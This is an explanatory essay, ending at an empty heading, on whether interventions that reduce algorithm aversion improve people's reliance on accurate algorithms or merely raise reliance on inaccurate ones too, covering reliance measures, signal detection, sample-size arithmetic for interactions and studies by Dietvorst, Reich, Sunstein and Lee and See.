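# Whether interventions that reduce algorithm aversion also increase reliance on inaccurate algorithms

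## What it means for reliance on an algorithm to improve rather than merely rise

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even though it predicts better than they do, or better than the human adviser they prefer to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015. A hiring manager shows it by relying on an interview instead of a statistical forecast of job performance that has a better record. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that research on automation had already described the wider problem in 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the disuse of machines from their misuse and treated both as failures. The usual terms now are under-reliance, rejecting advice that one should have followed, and over-reliance, following advice that one should have rejected.

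Researchers have tried to overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms by letting them adjust an algorithm's output before it is final, explaining why it makes errors, telling them that it learns from experience, and describing how it arrives at a prediction. These are aversion-reducing interventions, which change what people hear, see or may do in order to make them use an algorithm more.

Most tests of interventions to reduce algorithm aversion used a good algorithm, meaning one that predicts better than its user does unaided. In these tests, every increase in use looks like an improvement. But people also encounter poor algorithms, which predict worse than they do. The same algorithm can be good for a novice and poor for a specialist. If an intervention also makes people follow poor algorithms more, they have become more compliant but no better at telling good algorithms from poor ones,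 and researchers cannot detect this by testing only a good algorithm.

### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is the extent to which people's final decisions follow the algorithm. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best course. Questionnaires are therefore a weak measure of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only .425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

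For numerical estimates the common measure is the weight of advice, which some papers call the shift rate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a teacher expects a student to score 60 on an exam, an algorithm predicts 80, and the teacher then settles on 65. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the algorithm, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The weight is 0.25 whatever the student actually scores. If the student scores 78, the revision cut the teacher's error from 18 points to 13, but if the student scores 50, it raised her error from 10 points to 15.

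When a task is a choice between two answers, researchers often measure reliance by counting how often people agree with the algorithm, or how often they switch answers after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them. They object that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Agreement can also be high without any reliance, when the person and the algorithm reach the same answer separately.

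Schemmer and colleagues get round this by asking for a decision before the advice as well as after it, and by keeping only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ. With two possible answers, one side must then be right and the other wrong. This gives two rates:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

relative self-reliance (RSR) = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

The index i runs over the tasks, and every term is 1 or 0. CA is 1 when the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, and CAIR is 1 when the person also switched to the correct answer. IA is 1 when the person's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, and CSR is 1 when the person also kept the correct answer. If a participant answers wrongly at first and then receives correct advice on five tasks, and switches to the correct answer on two of them, the RAIR is 0.4. If the participant answers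 correctly at first and then receives wrong advice on four tasks, and keeps the correct answer on three of them, the RSR is 0.75.

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, because someone who never switches has a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always switches has the reverse. Reliance should be judged by the difference between the rate of switching to right advice, which is RAIR, and the rate of switching to wrong advice, which is 1 − RSR. To try out their measure, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with the help of an AI system, and picked the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, RSR was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants were slow to switch whatever the advice, switching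 to right advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's recommendation has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before they see the recommendation, and that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed still asked for a first answer, which is the only direct way to see whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

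### Good algorithms and right advice

People can match their reliance to accuracy at two levels. They can rely more on a good algorithm than on a poor one, and they can follow a single algorithm more when its advice is right than when it is wrong. In both cases, the quantity of interest is discrimination, which is reliance where following the algorithm is right minus reliance where following it is wrong.

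How much the second question matters depends on the kind of errors the algorithm makes. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Talone, separate random errors from systematic ones. Users can't spot random errors, so if all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow an algorithm that is more accurate on average than they are, and never follow one that is less accurate. They only have to decide which algorithms to follow. Systematic errors have a pattern that users can notice. Suppose a program regularly mistakes sarcastic reviews for sincere ones. A user who has noticed this can override it on those reviews, follow it on the rest, and be more accurate than either would be alone.

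A person can do well at one level and poorly at the other. A doctor may rightly stop using a bad diagnostic program and then accept every mistake made by the good one that replaces it. Another doctor may be fairly good at catching individual errors but not know which of two programs has been more accurate.

Decisions can become more accurate without people getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with a hypothetical AI system that is right in 70% of its yes-or-no recommendations. At first, people follow half of the recommendations, cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, and decide correctly 50% of the time. One intervention lowers the share they follow to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and both increase accuracy to 60%. These totals imply that people who received the first intervention follow 43% of the right recommendations and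 none of the wrong ones, while people who received the second follow 86% of the right recommendations and all of the wrong ones. The second group has become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, even though its accuracy rose as much as the first group's.

The reason is plain from the formula that Schoeffer and colleagues give for people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. If they follow a share A of the recommendations, and the system is right with probability p, their expected accuracy is

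A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

Suppose people make binary decisions with advice from an algorithm that is right 70% of the time, and they cannot tell when it is wrong. If they follow its advice 90% of the time instead of 50%, their accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, although their judgement has not improved. Schoeffer and colleagues consider only systems that do better than chance. With an algorithm that is right 40% of the time, the same increase in reliance lowers accuracy from 50% to 42%. In a study that tests only one good algorithm, accuracy can therefore rise simply because people follow its advice more often.

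### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty, offers a way to keep compliance and judgement apart. It splits behaviour into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person separates good advice from bad. The criterion, written c, is how readily the person accepts advice at all, and a lower value means readier acceptance. For good and poor algorithms the formulas are

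d' = z(good) − z(poor)

c = −½ [z(good) + z(poor)]

where "good" and "poor" stand for the rates of reliance on each algorithm, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive numbers and lower rates negative ones.

Suppose that without any intervention, people rely on a good algorithm 50% of the time and on a poor one 40% of the time. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(40%) is −0.25, d' is 0.25 and c is 0.13. Suppose also that intervention A raises reliance to 70% on the good algorithm and 60% on the poor one, while intervention B raises reliance on the good algorithm to 70% but lowers reliance on the poor one to 20%.

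| | Reliance on good algorithm | Reliance on poor algorithm | Discrimination | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Intervention A | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Intervention B | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Intervention A shifts the criterion substantially but leaves sensitivity almost unchanged, so reliance rises uniformly, on accurate and inaccurate advice alike. Intervention B multiplies sensitivity by more than five and barely changes the criterion.

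If an experiment tested only the good algorithm, the two interventions would look equally effective, because each raises reliance on it by 20 points. Averaging over both algorithms would be even more misleading. Mean reliance rises from 45% to 65% under A and stays at 45% under B, so a researcher who wanted to reduce aversion and looked only at average use would keep A and drop B.

Percentages and d' can lead to different conclusions, though. If an intervention makes people much more willing to accept any advice, reliance on the good algorithm might rise from 50% to 90% and reliance on the poor one from 40% to 85%. Discrimination then halves from 10 percentage points to 5, while d' stays at about 0.25. Rates near the ceiling have little room to move, and d' allows for that, but it assumes that people's impressions of both algorithms follow normal distributions of equal width. Brysbaert (2019),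 in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, repeats a general warning that when the difference between two effects is smaller than either of the main effects in the experiment, it may reflect only a nonlinear relation between what people think and the response scale. Uri Simonsohn wrote in 2017 on the statistics blog Data Colada that, in the models researchers usually fit to yes-or-no answers, the estimate of such a difference can even have the opposite sign to its effect on the answers themselves. Small differences in discrimination are therefore worth reporting in both percentage points and d'.

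### The experiment the question needs

To find out whether an intervention improves reliance or merely raises it, researchers have to vary both the intervention and the quality of the algorithm. They randomly assign participants to four groups, with or without the intervention and with a good or a poor algorithm. They then judge the intervention by the interaction, which is the change it causes with the good algorithm minus the change it causes with the poor one. The interaction is 20 − 20 = 0 points for intervention A and 20 − (−20) = 40 points for intervention B.

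An experiment that varies only one factor covers only half of the design. For instance, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with help from two versions of an AI model, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many cases of dengue fever. Experiments like this can show how the quality of the training data affects reliance, but not how an aversion-reducing intervention would affect it, because no participant received one.

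The same layout works for right and wrong advice from a single algorithm. Each participant can then see both kinds of advice, so stable differences between cautious and trusting people cancel out and the experiment needs fewer participants.

Interactions are expensive to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Take N participants in four equal groups, and let σ be the spread of the answers within a group. The main effect of the intervention, its average effect over both algorithms, compares one half of the participants with the other half. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

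√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction involves four separate averages, each from only a quarter of the participants:

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of N, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power takes four times as many participants.

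Suppose each participant decides once whether to follow the algorithm, so that σ is at most 0.5. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which requires an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a main effect of 20 percentage points then takes about 200 participants. Detecting an interaction of 20 points, as when an intervention adds 30 points of reliance on the good algorithm and 10 on the poor one, takes about 800. If it adds 25 and 15, the interaction is 10 points and detecting it takes about 3,100 participants, sixteen times as many as the main effect, which is the factor in Gelman's title. For medical trials, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) reported in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect had 29% power for an interaction of equal size.

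Gelman adds that the penalty disappears when the intervention works in only one group. If it adds 40 points with the good algorithm and nothing with the poor one, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, and detecting either takes the same number of people. But earlier experiments on aversion mostly tested only a good algorithm, so they were designed to detect the full 40-point effect, and detecting an interaction of that size takes a larger sample. Simonsohn makes this comparison in another Data Colada post. If a first study compared two groups with 100 people in total, a second study that tests whether the effect vanishes under a new condition needs at least 400 to have the same power. If the effect drops by 70% instead of vanishing, the second study needs 800.

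Many experiments will therefore be too small to find a significant interaction. A nonsignificant interaction does not show that the intervention raised reliance on good and poor algorithms equally. With 400 participants and one decision each, the standard error of the interaction is about 10 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points to either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would be consistent with an intervention that adds 30 points of reliance on the good algorithm and 10 on the poor one, or the reverse. Researchers who want to claim a uniform rise should state beforehand how large a difference they would still consider negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. For a margin of 5 points either way, they would need more than 6,000 participants.

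*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The effect of the explanations on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (an estimated difference of 0.143 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.165). The paper rightly warns against taking its results as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The results also don't show that explanations increase reliance on both equally, because the estimate is too imprecise. Its confidence interval allows the factor by which explanations change the odds of following right advice to be anywhere from about 16% smaller to about 59% larger than the factor for wrong advice.

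Schemmer and colleagues make the opposite mistake. When their participants saw which words had driven the AI system's verdict, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a significant change. They infer that people had not simply relied on the advice more often, because then RSR would have fallen significantly. But the standard error of that change, calculated from their reported test, is about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 5. That range includes a fall of 9.3 points, which would match the rise in RAIR and make this a uniform rise in reliance.

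The loss in RSR is sometimes large enough to detect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had mattered to the AI, and a lower RSR than those who received no explanation. Even there, the intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR.

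## The view that more reliance is a gain because algorithms usually do better

Researchers who try to reduce algorithm aversion usually start from evidence comparing the accuracy of algorithms and people. If algorithms predict better in most cases, then most of the extra reliance will be on algorithms that outperform people. On this view, relying more on all algorithms should improve decisions on average, even if people get no better at telling good algorithms from poor ones.

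Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compared two ways of making a prediction or diagnosis from the same data about a person. A clinician can weigh the data informally, or a formula can combine them mechanically. In 136 studies, the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the clinician. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, but it was seldom worse, so always following the formula would often have improved accuracy and rarely reduced it.

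### People abandon algorithms that beat them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with about 2,400 participants, on why people pass up this gain. In three of them, participants played admissions officers and predicted the class percentile of real business students from information such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, they predicted US states' ranks by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, a human's results, both or neither, and then asked which forecaster should determine their bonus.

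People's average error was larger than the model's every time, by 15% to 29% for the students and 90% to 97% for the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human forecast, 610 saw the model make the smaller average error. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that varied whether participants saw them, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

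If people abandon a better forecaster after seeing it make a few mistakes, they lose money, and anything that overcomes their reluctance should help. But Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that predicted better than people, by a margin that differed between the two tasks. Abandoning the model was therefore always a mistake in these experiments, although the same readiness to abandon an algorithm after a few errors would protect people from a poor one.

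### Letting people adjust the forecasts

The best-known remedy came from the same researchers three years later. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think an algorithm is wrong about a case, so they let some participants make limited changes to a model's forecasts. In the first three of their four studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's before making 20 forecasts for a bonus. Among those who chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust every forecast up to a limit, and some could overrule any 10 of the 20.

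| | Forecast | Model's average error, as stated to participants | Chose the model when they could not adjust it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (288 people) | Students' percentiles on a maths test | 17.5 percentiles | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 forecasts) |
| Study 2 (1,040 people) | States' ranks in air passengers | 4.3 ranks | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 forecasts) |
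| Study 3 (816 people) | Students' percentiles on a maths test | 17.5 percentiles | 47% | 71% (by up to 10); 71% (by up to 5); 68% (by up to 2) |

In the third study, cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, averaging 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

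Accuracy mostly rose along with use of the model. In the first and third studies, every group that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not. In the second, the gain among people who could adjust forecasts by up to 5 ranks fell just short of statistical significance. People who could overrule any 10 forecasts did no better than those who could overrule none, partly because they made larger changes. Another group in the first two studies received the model's forecasts to use as they liked, and they also made smaller errors than people who faced the all-or-nothing choice.

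The fourth study followed 818 people through two rounds of the student task. In the first round, the researchers assigned them to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to use them freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to follow it without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who used the model freely, 18.2 for those who used its forecasts unchanged, and 17.9 for those who adjusted them within the limit.

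Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gains in their first three studies to heavier use of the model, since people who could not adjust it were no worse at forecasting. The size of the gain depends on how much more accurate the model is than people's own forecasts. In the third study, letting people adjust the model raised the share who chose it by 23 percentage points. In the fourth, which used the same task, people who adjusted the model within the limit erred by 6.6 percentiles less than people who used their own forecasts. If that gap also held in the third study, the extra users lowered the average error by about 1.5 percentiles (23% of 6.6). This estimate is rough because people who insist on their own forecasts may be weaker forecasters. But if the model had been less accurate than people by the same margin, the same increase in use would have raised the average error by about 1.5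 percentiles.

In the fourth study, people who had used the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it after learning how large their errors had been. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts did not become significantly less satisfied or confident, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly less accurate. Being able to adjust the forecasts had made them more tolerant of error. This tolerance is useful when the model is good, because it keeps people from abandoning it over a few mistakes, but it could also keep them using a poor model when they should stop.

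Dietvorst and colleagues stated the models' errors truthfully and did not vary them within a task. They acknowledge that people might not accept a model that performs much worse than the two they used, and they call for studies of models with other levels of accuracy. The limit on adjustment would also matter with a poor model. People who can move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles stay close to them however bad they are, while people who can change them freely may correct some of the errors.

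### Showing people how the model works

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) later repeated this design and added an explanation of the model. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and participants learned that the model was off by 80 on average. Half of the conditions included graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's prediction.

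People were again more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, against 51.1% of those who could not change the predictions. Their average error was also lower, at 109.5 bicycles instead of 128.3. People who received the predictions and could use them freely had an average error of 100, which was not significantly different from that of the group limited to changes of 50.

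Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that was not significant. With 180 people making this choice, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18, so the graphs could have had a useful effect or a harmful one. Average error was about 7 bicycles lower with the graphs, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting such a small effect on accuracy with 95% power would have required 1,289 participants. They did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment confirms only that adjustment increases the use of a fairly good model in a third kind of task.

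### Telling people that an algorithm learns

Another way to reduce aversion is to change how people interpret an algorithm's mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, argue that people forgive human errors because they expect humans to learn from them, but see an algorithm that errs as broken. In seven studies with 2,500 participants, the researchers first documented this belief and then tried to correct it.

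In the first two studies, participants rated humans as more capable than algorithms of learning on the job, both when recommending treatment for a disease and when judging personality. When a psychologist and an algorithm had each evaluated personality correctly 80% of the time, participants trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 versus 4.62 on a seven-point scale) and thought the psychologist much more able to learn from mistakes.

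In the third study by Reich and colleagues, some participants read only that the algorithm was correct 80% of the time. Others read that it had been correct 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year. The improving record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 but did not change trust in a psychologist with the same record. In the fourth study, participants chose between the algorithm and the psychologist. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it, compared with 50.5% when they read that it was correct 80% of the time and 66.3% when they read about its improvement.

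These two studies do not quite hold accuracy constant. If an algorithm was correct in 70% of its evaluations over the first six months and 80% over the whole year, and it made about as many in each half, then it was correct in 90% in the second half. Participants who worked this out had a good reason to prefer the improving algorithm. The last study avoids this problem. An algorithm chose artworks for an online gallery, and participants were told either that 65% of its choices sold over two years, or that 55% sold two years ago, 60% last year and 65% so far this year. Preference for the algorithm over a human curator was still higher when participants saw the improvement, but only 48 compared with 41 on a scale where 50 means no preference.

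The remaining two studies tested the label "machine learning." In one, a dating company's recommendations had been good matches 85% of the time. People trusted a "traditional analytical algorithm" with this record less than a "machine learning algorithm" that learned from each mistake (4.47 against 5.05). In the other, people could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to the computer, and they received no information about accuracy. When the researchers called the program an algorithm, 43.6% of people left the estimate to it, compared with 66.7% when they called it a machine learning algorithm.

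The stated success rates ranged from 65% to 85% across the studies, and two studies gave none. Within each study, Reich and colleagues compared only algorithms with the same final success rate. They measured trust, preference and choice, but not whether people's choices were right. In two studies they promised a reward for choosing accurately, then gave it to everyone. There is good evidence that telling people an algorithm learns makes them more willing to use it. But we can only infer that this improves their decisions, based on how well algorithms generally perform. That inference is weakest for the artwork label, which raised use by 23 points among people who did not know how accurate the program was.

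### The policy argument

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, apply the argument to law and government. American agencies already use algorithms, or are likely to, in areas such as tax audits, immigration and bail. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do, resistance to it leads to avoidable harm, and in medicine it may cause deaths. Sunstein and Gaffe trace aversion to several sources, including a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort, a belief that human experts know things an algorithm cannot, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and harsher reactions to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. Each source suggests a remedy. Officials could explain why the algorithm works, show people vividly what it achieves, make it easy to use or make it the default.

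Their reasoning has a simple arithmetical core. If a share S of decisions follows an algorithm with accuracy a, and people make the rest with accuracy h, then

overall accuracy = S × a + (1 − S) × h.

Raising the share of decisions made using the algorithm by d changes overall accuracy by d × (a − h), where a is the algorithm's accuracy and h is people's accuracy. For example, if the algorithm is right 80% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, increasing its use from 50% to 70% of decisions raises overall accuracy from 75% to 77%.

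Sunstein and Gaffe also point out that people who understand an algorithm better may both use it more and overrule it more, often wrongly, as drivers do when they think they know better than a navigation app. In the example, if overruling lowers the accuracy of decisions made with the algorithm from 80% to 77%, overall accuracy is 74.9%, which eliminates the entire gain. They conclude that the net effect of making algorithms easier to understand is an open question.

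### When a uniform rise pays

The same test can apply to single decisions. Take yes-or-no decisions on which a person and an algorithm disagree, and let following the algorithm be right in a share p of these cases. A uniform rise of d in following corrects pd of the decisions and spoils (1 − p)d of them. As in the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues, the share of right choices therefore changes by

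(2p − 1)d.

The net gain is positive when p is above one half. If p is 0.8 and the intervention raises the rate at which people follow the algorithm by 20 percentage points, it corrects 16 decisions in every 100 and makes 4 wrong, a net gain of 12 correct decisions. If p is 0.4, the same intervention corrects 8 and makes 12 wrong, a net loss of 4.

Those figures treat every decision as equally important. If rightly following gains g and wrongly following loses l, the rise pays only if

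pg > (1 − p)l, which is the same as p > l ÷ (g + l).

If the algorithm is right in 80% of disagreements (p = 0.8), following it more often does more good than harm as long as the harm from following a wrong recommendation is less than four times the gain from following a right one. At p = 0.4, the gain must be more than one and a half times the harm. The two can be very unequal. A radiologist might want to call a patient back for more tests when a program advises against it. Following the program's advice spares a healthy patient needless tests if the advice is right, but misses a cancer if it is wrong. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as needless testing, the program must be right in more than 95% of such disagreements for a general increase in following it to do more good than harm.

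An algorithm's overall accuracy can overstate p. Suppose that a program is right 80% of the time, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 24 cases out of 100 only the program is right, and in 14 only the doctor is. They agree in the other 62, so it makes no difference there whether the doctor follows the program. The program is therefore right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, which makes p 63%. Raising reliance then stops being beneficial once the harm from following a wrong recommendation is 1.7 times the benefit from following a right one. If p were 80%, the threshold would be four times.

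Still, this example partly supports the defenders. Only the program is right in 24 cases and only the doctor in 14, and the difference of 10 equals the gap between their accuracies. The two differences are always equal, however the errors overlap, because cases in which both are right or both are wrong affect neither. When all errors are equally serious, a uniform rise in reliance therefore improves decisions whenever the algorithm is more accurate than the person using it, even if nobody knows which of its recommendations are wrong. When some errors are more serious than others, average accuracy is not enough, and one also has to know how often the algorithm is right in the disagreements where a mistake would do the most harm.

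### How often algorithms beat the people who use them

The evidence on p is mostly indirect, because researchers usually report who was more accurate overall, not who was right when the two disagreed. These overall comparisons favour algorithms. Grove and colleagues found that algorithms had a substantial advantage in a third to nearly half of studies. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human forecaster make 10 or 15 forecasts saw the model do better. In the bicycle experiment, only one of the 68 people who turned down the model and predicted unaided made smaller errors than it did.

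But among the 212 people in that experiment who had access to the model's predictions, 67 beat it. Some must have been lucky, since small changes to 20 predictions can help by chance. Bohlen and colleagues think access to the predictions let people correct some of the model's shortcomings. If so, following the model exactly was not best for everyone, even though almost nobody could match it without seeing its predictions.

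Averages also hide differences between users. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but did worse than the best 10%. An intervention that made all judges rely on it more would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best. Sunstein and Gaffe doubt that anyone could easily identify the best judges in time to exempt them.

All these experiments gave the algorithm and the person the same information, or nearly the same. At work, people often know something that helps the prediction and that the algorithm does not use. Sunstein and Gaffe describe IT support staff who rejected an algorithm's advice because they foresaw damage to other systems that the algorithm did not take into account. Dietvorst and colleagues cite supply-chain experts whose large corrections to computer forecasts reduced error, although their many small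 corrections did not. Where users have such knowledge, p is lower than a comparison on equal information suggests.

Researchers had also built or chosen the algorithms in these comparisons for the task at hand, so it is doubtful that the results apply to consumer products. For example, the dating algorithm in the study by Reich and colleagues had a record of 85% good matches because the researchers wrote that figure into its description. Sunstein and Gaffe, reviewing the field two years later, knew of no clear evidence on how accurate real dating algorithms are.

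### Using the measures only for proven algorithms

Defenders respond to the case in which p is 0.4 by recommending these measures only for algorithms that have already proved better than the people who would use them. Sunstein and Gaffe, for example, would teach people about the superiority of algorithmic judgements "if they are indeed superior", and they call aversion unobjectionable where people do better.

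The answer is sound for the cases it covers. If a hospital has found a program more accurate than its own doctors on its own patients, and has no reason to think that the program's errors are more harmful, then getting doctors to follow it more will improve their decisions. The hospital does not have to wait for an intervention that also helps doctors recognise the program's errors, although such an intervention would be better. With p at 0.8 and a rise of 20 points, it could keep the 16 corrected decisions and avoid the 4 spoiled ones.

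Reich and colleagues advise marketing managers to mention an algorithm's capacity to learn "regardless of levels of performance or rate of improvement". They add that almost every algorithm now on the market could justifiably be labeled machine learning. They expect consumers to benefit because algorithms tend to outperform humans. But a company that follows this advice never has to check whether its own algorithm does, so the label would be applied to poor algorithms as well as good ones.

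An organisation with proof that its algorithm is better could also just show people the proof. Such a demonstration is honest only if the algorithm is better, whereas a label, a default or permission to adjust can accompany any algorithm. But the proof may not persuade people. In the 2015 experiments, most of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but were still less willing to bet on it than people who had seen no forecasts. This is the defenders' best reason for using measures that can accompany any algorithm, even when the algorithm is proven, and whoever uses them is responsible for checking its accuracy first.

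## The view that building trust raises reliance on poor algorithms too

People often cannot judge a machine's accuracy until they have worked with it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment such as autopilots and alarms, therefore hold that people can trust a machine too much as well as too little. In their view, an intervention that builds trust regardless of a machine's quality will also make people rely more on poor machines.

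Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, from disuse, which means neglecting it. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

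Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and in 2% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, it would sound correctly 99 times and falsely 1,998 times, so about 95% of the alarms would be false. An operator who becomes slow to respond has judged the alarm's record correctly, even though the slowness is dangerous when the alarm is real.

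Lee and See describe research by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, cite the same work as a successful case of publicising an alarm's trustworthiness. The rumour did make people more responsive, but by misinforming them about how often the alarms were false.

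### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches a machine's capability.

Calibration is how closely people's trust in a machine matches what it can do. If a doctor expects a diagnostic program to be right 90% of the time, but it is right 60% of the time, her trust is poorly calibrated. Resolution is how much people's trust changes with a machine's capability. If the doctor uses a second program that is right 90% of the time and trusts it only slightly more, her trust has low resolution.

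Trust can be specific in two ways. Functional specificity means trusting particular parts of a system according to what each can do, as when a pilot relies on an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, as when a driver trusts automatic steering less once snow covers the lane markings. People can manage at least functional specificity. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

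High resolution helps people choose between good and poor algorithms, and high specificity helps them choose between right and wrong advice from the same algorithm. Calibration can improve while neither of these does. Suppose that a doctor uses one program that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time, but expects 70% and 65%. An intervention that adds 20 points to both expectations raises them to 90% and 85%. Her trust in the better program is now perfectly calibrated, and the intervention would look completely successful in an experiment that tested only that program. But she now overestimates the worse program by 25 points instead of 5, and she still expects the two programs to differ by only 5 points.

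Many features that raise trust are unrelated to a system's capability. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more. More realistic images increased reliance on a system that pointed out targets, and detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly. A company can add such features to a poor system as easily as to a good one. In an experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, by contrast, the brightness of the display depended on how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Human-factors researchers don't object to raising trust this way, because trust in a poor source would not rise as much.

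### The camouflaged soldier

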